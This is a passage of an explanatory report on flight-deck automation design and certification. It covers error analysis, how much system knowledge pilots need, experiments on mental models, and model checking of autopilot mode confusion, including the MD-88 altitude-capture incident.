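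### Looking for errors on paper

Trials will miss rare errors, so it makes sense to look for them systematically beforehand. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) sets out a method that calls for a team with knowledge of human factors, flying, system design and system safety. The team breaks each crew task into small actions and checks each one against a list of ways it could go wrong. GAMA's example, a published list, has eleven entries, including failing to act, acting too early or too late, turning something too far, using the wrong control and misreading information.

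One action in using auto-descent is to set the altitude at which the descent should stop. Suppose that the pilot turns the knob too far and sets an altitude that is 2,000 feet too low. The team first follows this error through with no protection at all. In mountainous country the aircraft could hit the ground, so the severity is "Catastrophic". The team then considers what might prevent or limit the harm:

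- The autopilot could reject any altitude below the safe minimum for the area, so that the error has no effect.
- The display could show the selected altitude prominently enough for the other pilot to notice and correct it.
- If both pilots miss it, a terrain warning could give them time to climb.
- A confirmation step could make the error less likely in the first place.

The team judges whether these protections would be available and work in time, then rates the severity again. For an error in normal conditions, GAMA accepts a rating no worse than "Major", a category that includes a significant increase in the crew's workload. The confirmation step does not lower the severity rating, because it affects only how often the error happens.

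GAMA does let the applicant use likelihood at the end. If the severity is still too high after every practicable protection, the applicant may argue that the confirmation step, or something like it, makes the error no longer "reasonably expected in service", which would take it outside § 25.1302(d). This is an unquantified judgement about probability. The team makes the same judgement at the start, when it decides which errors to analyse. An authority should be hardest to persuade at the end, because the judgement can then excuse an error whose outcome would still be "Hazardous" or "Catastrophic".

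A manufacturer also needs to be careful about how much it relies on a second pilot to catch errors. GAMA counts one pilot checking the other's input as a protection. This is true on most flights, but the check helps little when a crew communicates as little as the one at Strasbourg did. GAMA also recommends assessing one error at a time, which keeps the work manageable but can miss accidents in which one mistake disables the check on another.

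The method works better for wrong inputs than for automation surprises. Auto-descent can leave its path in a tailwind without any pilot error. The analysis will catch this danger only if the team has listed noticing the deviation as a task and asked what happens when nobody does it. GAMA says the analysis should cover errors of thought and judgement as well as physical actions, so a careful team would include this task. Finding such tasks still depends on someone knowing that the system can change its behaviour without pilot input.

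GAMA does not present the method as a replacement for trials. The method covers more possible errors than a few simulator sessions can, but trials may reveal errors that the team never imagined.

### Handing the assumptions to those who set training

Evidence from trials depends on what the crews learned beforehand. If the pilots who flew auto-descent without difficulty had spent an hour in the simulator practising descents in a tailwind, the result applies to pilots with similar practice. It is much weaker evidence that an airline pilot who has only read a page about such descents would understand the system.

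The FAA therefore expects the applicant to share its assumptions with the people who approve training. While applying for a certificate, the applicant should propose the minimum training, checking and recent experience that pilots will need. The proposal goes to a Flight Standardization Board, an FAA group that evaluates what pilots need to fly a particular aircraft type. In Europe, EASA approves the equivalent requirements as "operational suitability data", which include a minimum training syllabus for the type.

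For auto-descent, the manufacturer would have to tell the board that the function can leave its path by itself, that the design relies on the crew to notice, and how much practice the trial crews had. Without this information, the result can be unsafe even if both sides do their jobs properly. The design office has shown that trained crews can manage the function, but the board sees one extra button on a familiar autopilot and has no reason to require the training.

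Flight deck designers also need information from aircraft in service. GAMA points out that manufacturers often monitor those aircraft through separate departments, although service reports "often reveal surprising ways pilots interpret indications". If airline crews keep missing the moment when auto-descent leaves its path, the designers were wrong to assume that crews would notice it, however well the trial crews did.

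## How much knowledge an operator needs

The FAA does not require crews to know much of a system's functional logic. This assumes that someone who knows what a system does can run it safely without knowing how it works inside. Psychologists have tested versions of this assumption on simple devices by teaching two groups to use the same machine and explaining its workings to only one.

### A panel, two groups and ten procedures

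In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) started from two intuitions that they considered equally strong. One was that knowing how a device works should help people use it. The other was that people can use a device without this knowledge, since almost everybody could dial an overseas call but very few knew how the telephone system worked.

Their device was a small panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. They recruited 40 people on a university campus and split them evenly into two groups. The rote group learned only sequences of switch settings. The model group first studied a description and a diagram of what supposedly lay behind the panel. In this description, power flowed from a starship through a booster into two accumulators, and the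 selector and buttons released it from one of these into a "phaser bank", a weapon from the television series Star Trek. Everyone in this group had to answer every question in a quiz correctly before going on.

Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for a device in working order and eight for a device with a failed component. Everyone practised each procedure until they performed it correctly three times in a row. They took one test straight after the training, another in which Kieras and Bovair invited them to find shortcuts, and a third about a week later.

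| Measure | Rote group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct responses, all tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct responses after a week | 71% | 78% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

The largest difference was in the shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair deliberately made four of the procedures longer than necessary. For example, if the booster's light stays dark after the power comes on, the device cannot fire, so the user can report the fault at once. But in the procedure they were taught, people first set the selector and pressed a firing button. Someone who knew what the light was attached to could see that these steps were pointless.

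Rote learning was nearly enough for normal operation. A week after training, with everything working and the main accumulator selected, 95% of the rote group's responses were correct, compared with 99% of the model group's. When the secondary accumulator had failed, the rote group's score was 63% and the model group's was 100%.

The model did not help with every failure, however. In one, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers would not fire. The light showed that the accumulator worked, so the fault had to be in the phaser bank, and switching to the other accumulator could not help. At least 80% of the people in each group switched anyway. They seem to have reduced their training to a rule of thumb (if one accumulator doesn't work, try the other), even though the model group had studied a diagram that showed why switching would fail.

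The model group also sometimes gave up on the device without pressing the firing button, a mistake they made about three times as often as the rote group. Kieras and Bovair concluded that a model can impair some aspects of performance. Perhaps people who can reason about a fault are more willing to trust their reasoning and skip the check.

Kieras and Bovair suspected that the model mainly helped people work out steps they had forgotten. They tested this on ten more students, five with the model and five without, who had to discover the procedures while thinking aloud. The model group needed 7.4 actions on average to find a first procedure that takes at least seven. Four of the five students without the model started with a procedure that takes only five actions, but needed 26 to find it. When components began to fail, the model group took 9.2 actions per failure on the first run, while the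 group without the model took 23.1.

By its last run, the rote group needed no more actions than the model group. Trial and error had worked on a harmless panel, but a pilot close to the ground cannot try twenty settings to find out how an autopilot behaves. The rote group also came to distrust the device, calling it random or unreliable, and some members suspected the experimenters of changing the rules. The panel followed the same fixed logic for everyone, so a system can behave consistently and still be unpredictable to its user.

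### Which part of the explanation helped

The Star Trek explanation mixed a story, some invented physics and an account of how the parts of the device were connected. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated the connections from the rest in a third experiment. Thirty students had to work out how to operate the same panel. Some of them read about antimatter and "energon rings" in a text that never mentioned the controls. Others learned how the switches, lights and components were connected, but without the story or the physics, and with neutral component names such as "pulser". The remaining students received both kinds of information or neither. The table shows how many actions they tried, on average, before they reached the goal:

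| | No story or physics | Story and physics |
|---|---|---|
| No account of the connections | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Account of the connections | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Only the connections made a statistically reliable difference. Kieras calls these connections the "system topology", meaning which component feeds which, and where each control acts along the way. He also wrote a computer program that worked out the procedures from the topology and a few general rules about the flow of power, which shows that this information is sufficient in principle.

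The finding does not fit neatly with the FAA's distinction between behaviour and functional logic. The link between the selector and the accumulators was hidden inside the panel, so it belonged to the functional logic. But students who knew about the link could predict how the panel would respond in new situations, while those who had learned only the physics mostly could not. An internal fact mattered if it changed what the operator should do. This is close to EASA's test of relevance, which also depends on what the crew has to do.

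Kieras (1985), in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, set two conditions for teaching people how a device works. The information must be specific enough for them to work out the exact procedure, and working it out must have some advantage over learning it by rote. He applied the same reasoning to electronics technicians. A technician who replaces whole modules finds the faulty one by tracing where the power or signal stops, which requires knowing how the modules are connected but not Ohm's law or the physics of transistors.

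*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of research on what software users know, describes a similar experiment that Halasz and Moran ran with a calculator in the early 1980s. One group of students learned step-by-step sequences for standard calculations. The other also learned a model of how the calculator stored and moved numbers internally. The two groups did equally well on standard problems, but the group with the model did better on new ones. The result on standard problems agrees with the panel results, where the model made little difference to normal operation.

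The same review describes a study in which Schlager and Ogden taught students to search a database. Whether the training used a model of the system or a set of methods, students learned the kinds of query it covered faster, but they made errors and had difficulty with queries that differed from what they had learned. A model can therefore help a person handle situations beyond the procedures they were taught, but only if the model covers those situations.

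These devices are all much simpler than a flight management system. The panel had two power paths, its parts either worked or did not, and nobody operated it under pressure. Kieras and Bovair themselves warned that a model of a very complex system may be too complex to be worth learning.

### What pilots could not predict

Airline pilots have far more training and practice than the students in these experiments, so they might be expected to learn what their instructors left out. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, brought together two relevant studies. One collected pilots' experiences with the flight management system in service, and the other was an experiment on how well pilots understood the system and kept track of what it was doing.

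In both studies, Sarter and Woods found that pilots became proficient in standard operations through ground training and then line experience (ordinary airline flying). But even pilots with considerable line experience had trouble keeping track of what the system was doing in certain situations and had gaps in their understanding of how its functions worked together.

Pilots reported being surprised by mode changes they had not commanded. According to Sarter and Woods in *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, these changes happened when the system reached a target or acted to protect the aircraft. For example, an autopilot climbing at a set rate changes mode by itself when it reaches the selected altitude and levels off. Auto-descent makes a protective change when it leaves its path in a strong tailwind.

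A pilot who has learned the automation as a list of buttons and their results will find such changes hard to predict, because they are triggered by a condition inside the system, such as an altitude reached or a limit about to be exceeded, and not by a button press. Predicting them requires the same kind of knowledge that helped people with the panel.

The Strasbourg accident suggests that knowing how the modes work is not always enough. Sarter and Woods blamed the difficulties partly on opaque interfaces, which more teaching would not fix. Eye-tracking studies of mode displays address the interface problem more directly. In later work on the Airbus A320, published in 1997, Sarter and Woods again found that pilots were surprised by actions they had not commanded.

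### What experience teaches, and what it leaves out

Line flying gives pilots a lot of practice in common situations but little in rare ones, and an incorrect belief can survive for years if nothing happens to contradict it. Users of much simpler machines hold such beliefs too. In *Psychology of calculator languages*, Mayer and Bayman found that people disagreed about when a four-function calculator works out a result. Some thought it did so after each number, some after each operation key, and others only after the equals key. All the students they compared had experience with calculators, as *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* points out. The differences seldom matter for a simple sum, so everyday use does not correct the mistaken beliefs.

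According to Learmount, the FAA's 1996 review similarly found that pilots' opinions varied widely on which automation modes suited which phase of flight, and on whether to use the automation or switch it off in unusual situations. Some of this variation may reflect different airline procedures or personal preference. But the disagreement about unusual situations is worrying, because pilots have little chance to learn from a mistake in those situations.

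A Flight Safety Foundation task force examined 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997 and counted poor interaction with automatic flight systems as a causal factor in 20% of them. It attributed these cases to crews being unaware of the active mode or unfamiliar with the systems. The 20% figure does not separate these two problems, and better teaching would mainly help with unfamiliarity.

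The problem persisted as pilots got used to the technology. In an interim view quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the PARC/CAST working group on flight deck automation acknowledged major improvements in design, training and use over the previous decade, but incident reports suggested that crews still had difficulty with the automation. The group's final report in 2013 found that mode confusion continued, and that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to intervene. Lack of knowledge partly explains this reluctance, because a pilot who cannot tell whether the automation is behaving normally will not be sure when to take over.

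### When no procedure fits

Some researchers conclude from this that pilots need to understand more of the mechanism. AIN's *Cockpit Automation Still Very Much a Work in Progress* (2008) quotes David Woods, who also advised the FAA on its human factors report, as arguing that more automation "creates new knowledge and skill requirements". In his view, pilots now have to understand the automation as well as the aircraft, even though a designer may expect automation to reduce what they have to know.

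The usual theoretical argument comes from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who in 1983 distinguished three levels at which people control a system. At the skill level, they perform practised movements with little conscious thought, as when a pilot holds the wings level. At the rule level, they recognise a situation and apply a procedure they have learned for it. At the knowledge level, they don't recognise the situation or have no procedure that applies, so they have to reason from their understanding of how the system works.

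Crews do nearly all their work at the first two levels, so a training course can leave out much of how the system works without any visible effect. The omission matters only when a crew reaches the knowledge level and has to reason about the system without understanding its mechanism. In Kieras and Bovair's second experiment, students had to work out the procedures themselves, and those without a model of the device resorted to trial and error.

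Qantas Flight 32 is the standard example from aviation. On 4 November 2010, an engine of an Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments cut through wiring, fuel lines and hydraulic lines in the wing, and the aircraft's warning system produced a long series of failure messages. Each message had a checklist for that particular fault, but none covered this combination. The crew spent most of an hour working through the messages before landing safely.

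Some of the checklists called for moving fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance. The crew decided against it because they were not sure the fuel system was intact, and pumping fuel through damaged pipes could have made matters worse. A crew that knew only the procedure would have had no reason to stop. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said he stopped trying to follow every failure and asked instead what still worked, as if he were building a much simpler aircraft from the remaining parts.

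The case is good evidence that understanding can protect a crew from a procedure that no longer fits, but weaker evidence for teaching every crew a great deal more. Five pilots were on the flight deck, including two experienced captains who were there to carry out checks, and they had time to think. The knowledge that mattered in the fuel decision was also fairly simple. The crew had to know that the transfer would use pipes and valves in a damaged wing, but not how the software chose which messages to display.

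### The price of explaining more

Airlines have limited training time, so teaching crews how a system works leaves them less time to practise with it. This trade-off appeared even with the simple panel, where the model group spent an average of 19 minutes learning how the device worked and saved just under 13 minutes when learning the procedures. Kieras later described the time spent and the time saved as roughly equal. That description favours teaching the model, although he also noted that nobody had optimised the teaching material. The extra minutes improved performance after a week, but mostly in abnormal situations, so they would have been largely wasted if no such situations had arisen.

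Many people never use much of what a complex system offers. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* cites a study of the UNIX operating system in which 20 of the 400 available commands accounted for about 70% of use. A course that covered all 400 equally would mostly teach commands that its students rarely needed. When Carroll and Carrithers started new users of another program with a small but sufficient set of commands and introduced the rest gradually, the users learned faster and more successfully.

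Mistaken beliefs about a mechanism can also do harm. New users of word processors often think of them as typewriters, which helps with the letter keys but misleads them about the return key. Experts are at risk too. When Kieras asked people to operate unfamiliar laboratory equipment, experienced electronics technicians often tried to manage with hardly any instructions. Many plugged a lamp into the wrong socket of a medical stimulator and then spent a long time trying to make it work. A pilot with a detailed but slightly wrong theory of the autopilot could be worse off than one who knows less and checks the display.

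Kieras thought that only some people should learn to reason from a model. For someone who has to operate one piece of equipment under stress, he considered it best to practise specific procedures until they become automatic. This fits an engine failure on take-off, when a crew has seconds to act. For technicians who maintain many kinds of equipment, he recommended an understanding of general constraints. Airline pilots fall awkwardly between these two groups because they fly one type of aircraft, often under pressure, but occasionally meet a problem for which they have been given no procedure.

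Airline training has nevertheless moved towards what instructors call "need to know". Older ground schools taught pilots how the hydraulic, electrical and fuel systems were built, including parts that pilots could not see or operate from the cockpit. A "need to know" course starts from the pilot's tasks and leaves out whatever is not relevant to them. This approach agrees with Kieras's finding that general principles did not help people operate the panel.

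Deciding what pilots need to know is difficult. If course designers consider only normal flight and failures that have checklists, teaching the connections between systems will seem unnecessary, because the checklists already account for them. But pilots need to understand those connections when a checklist is missing or wrong, and a list of tasks drawn from checklists cannot include that situation. Sarter and Woods found that training for highly automated aircraft prepared pilots mainly for standard situations, as one would expect from a course designed this way.

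FAA guidance has since put more emphasis on what the automation is for. In 2022 the agency issued an advisory circular on flightpath management, its term for planning, carrying out and checking the control of an aircraft's path and energy. The FAA treats automation as one way to do this and hand flying as another, and recommends training in both and in monitoring. This gives pilots something to check the automation against. A pilot who knows that the aircraft should be at 10,000 feet by a certain point can notice when it isn't, even without knowing why, but needs to know more about the system to decide whether to correct its settings or disconnect it.

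### Conditions, dependencies and limits

The evidence favours teaching pilots more than a list of buttons but less than an engineer's account of the system. They should know when a system changes its behaviour, what it depends on, and what it cannot do. For auto-descent, this could fit on half a page. The main points are that the system leaves its path rather than exceed a speed limit, that it depends on the wind forecast, and that only the pilot can extend the speed brakes.

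A pilot who knows these facts can handle situations the instructor never mentioned. Suppose a controller asks for a lower speed halfway through the descent. The engines are already near idle, so the aircraft cannot easily slow down and stay on the path at the same time. The pilot can work out that it needs the speed brakes, as it would in a tailwind. Knowing the code or the equations that define the path would not help the pilot work this out.

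Course designers can use Kieras's two conditions to decide what belongs on the half page. They can list the situations in which a crew might have to work out what to do, then ask which facts about the system would lead the crew to the right action. They can leave out any fact that never changes the action. The list has to include situations without a checklist, and the designers will inevitably miss some. But a fact such as the dependence on the wind forecast is useful in many situations, including ones nobody listed.

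The evidence for this middle level is stronger for simple devices than for aircraft. The panel experiments compared people who had the relevant knowledge with people who did not. Sarter and Woods documented the gaps in pilots' knowledge, but they did not teach one group of pilots the missing conditions and measure the difference.

A short account is also useful only if it is correct. Suppose auto-descent leaves its path in one more situation, a rare combination of settings that the designers thought too unlikely to mention. A pilot who has learned the half page thoroughly will reason well from it and wrongly predict, with some confidence, that the aircraft will stay on the path.

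## Checking by formal model whether a simplified picture is safe

If engineers can list a system's modes, they can check mechanically whether a short account of it, such as the half page on auto-descent, leaves out a condition that matters. They write down how the system actually changes modes and how someone who believed the short account would expect it to change. They then compare the two for every possible sequence of events.

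Both descriptions take the form of a state machine, a list of states and of the events that move a system from one state to another. A lamp with a pull cord has two states, on and off, and one event, a pull. In the early 2000s, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel and a researcher at NASA developed the comparison for automated equipment. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, start from four elements:

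- The machine model contains every mode and every change of mode, whether the user triggers it or it happens automatically.
- The task specification sorts the machine's states into classes that the user must be able to tell apart.
- The interface determines which events the user can see.
- The user model is a smaller state machine, based on the manual, the training and the display.

They take the machine and the task as given, and ask whether the interface and the user model are good enough for them.

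The check runs the machine model and the user model side by side. Each state of this composite pairs a machine state with a user-model state. An event that the user can see moves both models, while a hidden event moves only the machine model. In an error state, the user model indicates the wrong task class. In a blocking state, the machine can make a visible change for which the user model has no transition. The user model can also contain a change that the machine will not make.

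### The climb that did not stop

An incident in a NASA simulator study illustrates such a fault. Everett Palmer of NASA described it in 1995, and Rushby (2002) retells it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. Twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach when they received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet in the altitude window, which armed the altitude capture, a function that levels the aircraft off at the selected height. He then selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute.

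As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a mode that holds airspeed, and three seconds later the autopilot began to level off. A tenth of a second after that, he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet without levelling off. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said, and stopped the climb at about 5,500 feet.

In fact, the capture had armed. When the autopilot began to level off, it switched to a separate levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. Turning the wheel then cancelled that mode, and nothing was left to stop the climb. The captain's remark suggests that he knew an armed capture would stop the aircraft, but not that it could be disarmed before the aircraft had levelled off.

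### Four states seen as three

Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, reduced this function to a machine with four states and compared it with a mental model that has three. The version here follows theirs in outline. In "hold", the aircraft keeps its present altitude. In "open climb", it climbs without a limit. In "armed climb", it climbs and will level off at the selected altitude. In "capture", it is levelling off there. The table shows the state that follows each event:

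| Present state | Pilot selects a climb rate | Pilot presses the altitude button | Pilot presses the hold button | Aircraft nears the altitude | Aircraft reaches the altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Open climb | No change | No change | – | – |
| Open climb | No change | Armed climb | Hold | – | – |
| Armed climb | No change | Open climb | Hold | Capture | – |
| Capture | **Open climb** | Open climb | Hold | – | Hold |

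The pilot's simpler picture has one state each for holding, an unlimited climb and a limited climb. In this picture, selecting a climb rate during a climb only changes how fast the aircraft climbs, and the altitude button adds or removes the limit. A limited climb ends in a hold when the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, and nothing special happens as it gets near.

The crew's task is to know whether the aircraft is holding its altitude, climbing with a limit or climbing without one. Armed climb and capture both belong to the class "climbing with a limit", so it seems reasonable to give them one name. Starting from a hold, the composite can reach these pairs:

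| Machine | User model | How the pair comes about | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | Starting point | Yes |
| Open climb | Unlimited climb | The pilot selects a climb rate | Yes |
| Armed climb | Limited climb | The pilot presses the altitude button | Yes |
| Capture | Limited climb | The aircraft nears the altitude | Yes |
| Open climb | Limited climb | The pilot selects a new climb rate | **No** |

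Every other event in the first four rows leads back to one of those rows. The fifth row is an error state, the one the MD-88 captain was in. His picture also had the aircraft levelling off at 5,000 feet, a change the machine would not make. The confusion could have deepened, because a pilot in this state who pressed the altitude button to remove the limit would instead set one.

### When two states may share a name

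The fault comes from merging armed climb with capture. Heymann and Degani give an exact condition for when merging is safe. Let c(p) be the task class of a state p, and let p·s be the state that the machine reaches from p after a sequence of events s. Two states p and q may share a name only if

c(p·s) = c(q·s) for every sequence s that can occur from both p and q.

The empty sequence counts, so p and q must themselves belong to the same class. They must also keep leading to the same class as each other, whatever the pilot does and whatever happens to the aircraft. Heymann and Degani call such states "specification compatible".

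Nobody can try every sequence, because there are infinitely many, but a step-by-step test gives the same answer. An analyst first marks every pair of states in different classes as failing, then works backwards, marking any pair that a single event can lead to a failing pair, until no new pair fails. Armed climb and capture fail at the first step back, because if the pilot selects a climb rate, armed climb continues but capture becomes an open climb. All the other pairs in this machine start in different classes, so an adequate picture for this task needs at least four states.

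This gives a precise version of the idea that crews need not know the functional logic. A difference between internal states can stay hidden if it never affects anything the crew must keep track of. Kieras's findings with his panel are consistent with this condition.

The answer depends heavily on the classes, however. If the manufacturer described the task as knowing only whether the aircraft was climbing or holding its altitude, all three climbing states would pass the test, and a picture with two states would produce no error states and no blocking states. Yet a pilot with that picture could not tell whether the climb was going to stop. The mathematics cannot reveal a distinction missing from the task description, so the manufacturer's statement of intended function is as important here as in the rule itself.

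### An indication or a change of logic

The designer could repair the example by showing the crew when capture begins. The aircraft nearing its altitude would then be a visible event, and the user model would have a fourth state, "levelling off", in which selecting a climb rate removes the limit. The composite now has four pairs, each matching a machine state with its own counterpart:

- hold with hold
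- open climb with unlimited climb
- armed climb with armed climb
- capture with levelling off

The error state has gone, but the pilot has one more state to recognise and an exception to remember.

The MD-88 simulator already had such an indication. When the autopilot began to level off, one window on the mode display went blank and another changed to show the capture mode. The captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second later, far too soon to have read the display and responded to it. The repair works in the model because the model does not include reaction times.

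The designer could instead change the logic so that selecting a climb rate during capture returns the aircraft to an armed climb. Both merged states would then respond to the wheel by staying in the class "climbing with a limit". The composite again has four pairs:

- hold with hold
- open climb with unlimited climb
- armed climb with limited climb
- capture with limited climb

The pilot's original picture is now correct, so there is no exception to teach. This repair fits the FAA's advice to avoid actions whose effect depends on the active mode. But the four-state model contains no heights or speeds, so it cannot show whether the aircraft would still have room to level off. An aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet per minute covers the last 500 feet to its target altitude in 7.5 seconds.

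### Letting a computer search

The five pairs above can be checked in a table, but checking real equipment takes a computer. A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated condition. If it finds such a state, it prints the sequence of events that led there. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used a model checker called Murphi. He described the autopilot with two variables, one for its mode and one for whether the capture was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot believed that a capture was active. The condition was that this belief should be true exactly when the autopilot had armed the capture or begun to level off.

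Murphi found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz PC. In it, the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot then selects vertical speed, as happened in the simulator.

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had already analysed the incident. As Rushby describes their method, they went through a formal description of the autopilot by hand, looking for features known to cause mode errors, such as mode changes without pilot input. Their repair kept the capture armed until the autopilot reached the altitude and went into altitude hold. Rushby put this repair into his model and ran the search again. He then kept changing the logic until the search found nothing:

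| Logic of the autopilot | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Original | Selecting a vertical speed while levelling off removes the limit |
| Capture stays armed until altitude hold engages | Pressing the hold button in a climb disarms the capture, but the pilot believes it is still armed |
| The hold button suspends the capture without disarming it | Pressing the altitude button while levelling off disarms the capture, but the aircraft levels off anyway |
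| The autopilot also ignores the altitude button while levelling off | No errors in seven reachable states |

Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with the autopilot's other goals or make it switch rapidly back and forth between modes. Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot, so the later surprises may not exist on either aircraft. They still show how easily a sensible repair can create a new problem, even in a system this small.

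The success in the last row also depends on the generous assumption that the pilot notices when the autopilot ignores the altitude button. In Rushby's model, the pilot's belief stays the same when this happens, although this pilot's picture contains no levelling-off mode in which the button could stop working. A pilot who assumed that the press had worked would be wrong again. In this situation, the FAA wants the system to indicate clearly that it has rejected an input.

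### The smallest adequate picture

Checking one proposed picture after another can take a long time, and the first that passes may be more complicated than necessary. Heymann and Degani therefore turned the test into a method for generating the smallest adequate pictures. They demonstrated it on a simplified vehicle transmission with low, medium and high speeds. The transmission shifts automatically among three internal modes in low, two in medium and three in high. The driver changes speed with a lever and needs to know which speed the vehicle is in and which it will enter next.

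Pushing the lever up selects medium from either of the first two low modes but high from the third, so a display with only the words "low", "medium" and "high" is inadequate. Heymann and Degani tested a version that divided "low" into two display modes, one for each result, and switched from the first to the second at an automatic up-shift. After one such shift, the driver would expect the lever to select high, but it would still select medium.

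Their procedure checks all 28 pairs of the eight states. The two medium modes are compatible, as are the three high modes, but each low mode has to stay separate, even though the first two respond to the lever in the same way. One automatic up-shift leads from the first low mode to the second, and another leads from the second to the third, where the lever does something else. A driver who could not tell the first two apart would not know what the lever would do after the next up-shift. The smallest adequate picture therefore has five states.

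Five states are the minimum only if all automatic up-shifts look alike to the driver. If the display showed which speed the lever would select next, the driver would no longer have to count shifts, the first two low modes would pass the test, and four states would be enough. A designer can therefore sometimes reduce what people have to remember by showing the result of an action instead of the internal events that lead to it.

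After merging the states, the procedure simplifies the events. The display can leave out an event that never changes the state of the reduced model, and can combine events that always have the same effect. In a second example, Heymann and Degani reduced an abstract machine from nine states and 25 transitions to five states and 16 transitions. Some machines have several equally small pictures, and human factors specialists and engineers then choose between them.

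Heymann and Degani admit that the results are not always intuitive. This could make them hard for pilots to remember, and a slightly larger picture may be easier to retain if its states correspond to something familiar. The size of the smallest picture is still a useful warning. Rushby suggests that if an adequate model needs many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably. Counting the states would therefore help to check, at least partly, EASA's expectation that crews can retain what they need to know.

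### Size, timing and use in certification

Rushby's models had between 7 and 14 states. Engineers who check computer hardware routinely search tens of millions of states, but an aircraft can have more. Twenty independent on-off settings have about a million combinations, and 40 have about a trillion. Quantities such as altitude and speed add far more. Analysts therefore simplify, for example by recording whether the aircraft is near its selected altitude instead of its exact height.

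Some simplifications are harmless. Rushby's model allowed physically impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it. These can cause false alarms, but they cannot hide a real mismatch between the autopilot and the pilot's picture of it. Leaving out a mode or a sensor failure, however, can hide a mismatch. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) describes formal verification as proof about an "appropriately scaled" model, so someone must still judge whether the scale is appropriate. The method also requires people to list the system's modes, which may not be possible for systems that learn from data.

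Timing is also difficult to check, because a model checker can explore every order of events, but a simple one does not represent how quickly they follow one another. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined model checking with a simulation in which separate software agents interact over time. They aimed to find automation surprises early in the design process, before a manufacturer has a finished flight deck to test.

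In the late 1990s, NASA's Langley Research Center led an initiative on using formal methods to find mode confusion. Lüttgen and Carreno studied a flight guidance system as part of it in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (1999). Campos and Harrison (2001) pointed out that the analyses by Leveson and Palmer and by Rushby were retrospective and drew on experience from flight simulations. An analyst who knows what went wrong also knows which details to put in the model, so finding the same fault again is weak evidence that the method works on new designs. The extra surprises Rushby found in the repaired logic are better evidence, because he had no incident to guide him to them.

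Aviation authorities already accept formal proofs as evidence about software. DO-333, a supplement on the subject published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA, covers whether software meets its requirements. Software that meets its requirements can still surprise a pilot if the requirements themselves contain the confusing behaviour. To show compliance with the rule on crews and equipment, an applicant could submit a comparison of machine and user models as analysis, one of the kinds of evidence that the FAA accepts. There is little public sign that applicants do this. GAMA's guidance of 2024 and 2025 relies on paper analysis by specialists and on simulator trials.

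The comparison would be most useful before those trials, because a few crews may never turn the wheel in the few seconds when it matters. A model checker can supply the exact sequence for a scenario, and the trial can then test whether crews notice the problem and recover.

### The pilot in the model

A user model based on a manual represents someone who has learned the manual completely, but real pilots differ from this model. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected behaviours of aircraft automation. Depending on the scenario, 19% to 86% of the answers were complete and correct. A design can therefore pass the formal check and still surprise many of the people who fly it.

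Analysts can make the imaginary pilot less perfect. Rushby mentions research by Javaux and Polson suggesting that people unconsciously simplify what they have learned by dropping the parts they rarely use. Rushby proposes simplifying the training material in the same way and testing what remains against the real system. A picture that passes only if the pilot remembers every rare exception would then rightly fail.

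Rushby also modelled forgetting directly. He added an event called "whoops", which could occur at any time and reversed the pilot's belief about whether the capture was active. As expected, Murphi found many errors. He then gave the autopilot a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and had the pilot check the light before every action and believe what it showed. With this check and the repaired logic, the pilot's belief was correct after every action, even if the pilot regularly remembered the wrong state beforehand.

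Other researchers have modelled more of the pilot's work. Siminiceanu and Bass, with Matthew Bolton, developed a language for describing the tasks people perform with a system, so that analysts can include normal human behaviour when they verify larger systems. This can expose combinations of human action and machine response that a model of the modes alone would leave out.

Rushby acknowledges that his approach covers only a small part of human thinking. It does not deal with a pilot who has trouble recalling the right mental model or has too much else to attend to. In his model, looking at the light takes no time and the pilot never skips it.

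## Displays and controls that make behaviour visible

A manufacturer can make an indication as reliable as the light in Rushby's model, but real pilots do not always check it. Whether a crew notices it and draws the right conclusion depends on its position, its wording, and what else the crew is doing.

The FAA circular lists five things that a crew should be able to see while supervising an automated system. For auto-descent in a strong tailwind, a designer might show them like this:

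| What the crew should see | What the display might show |
|---|---|
| Their own entries | The altitude the pilot selected, 10,000 feet |
| What the system is doing | "Holding speed" |
| What it is trying to achieve | The limiting speed, next to the actual speed |
| What it will do next | "Level off at 10,000" |
| Changes from one state to another | A box around the label for a few seconds after the aircraft leaves its path |

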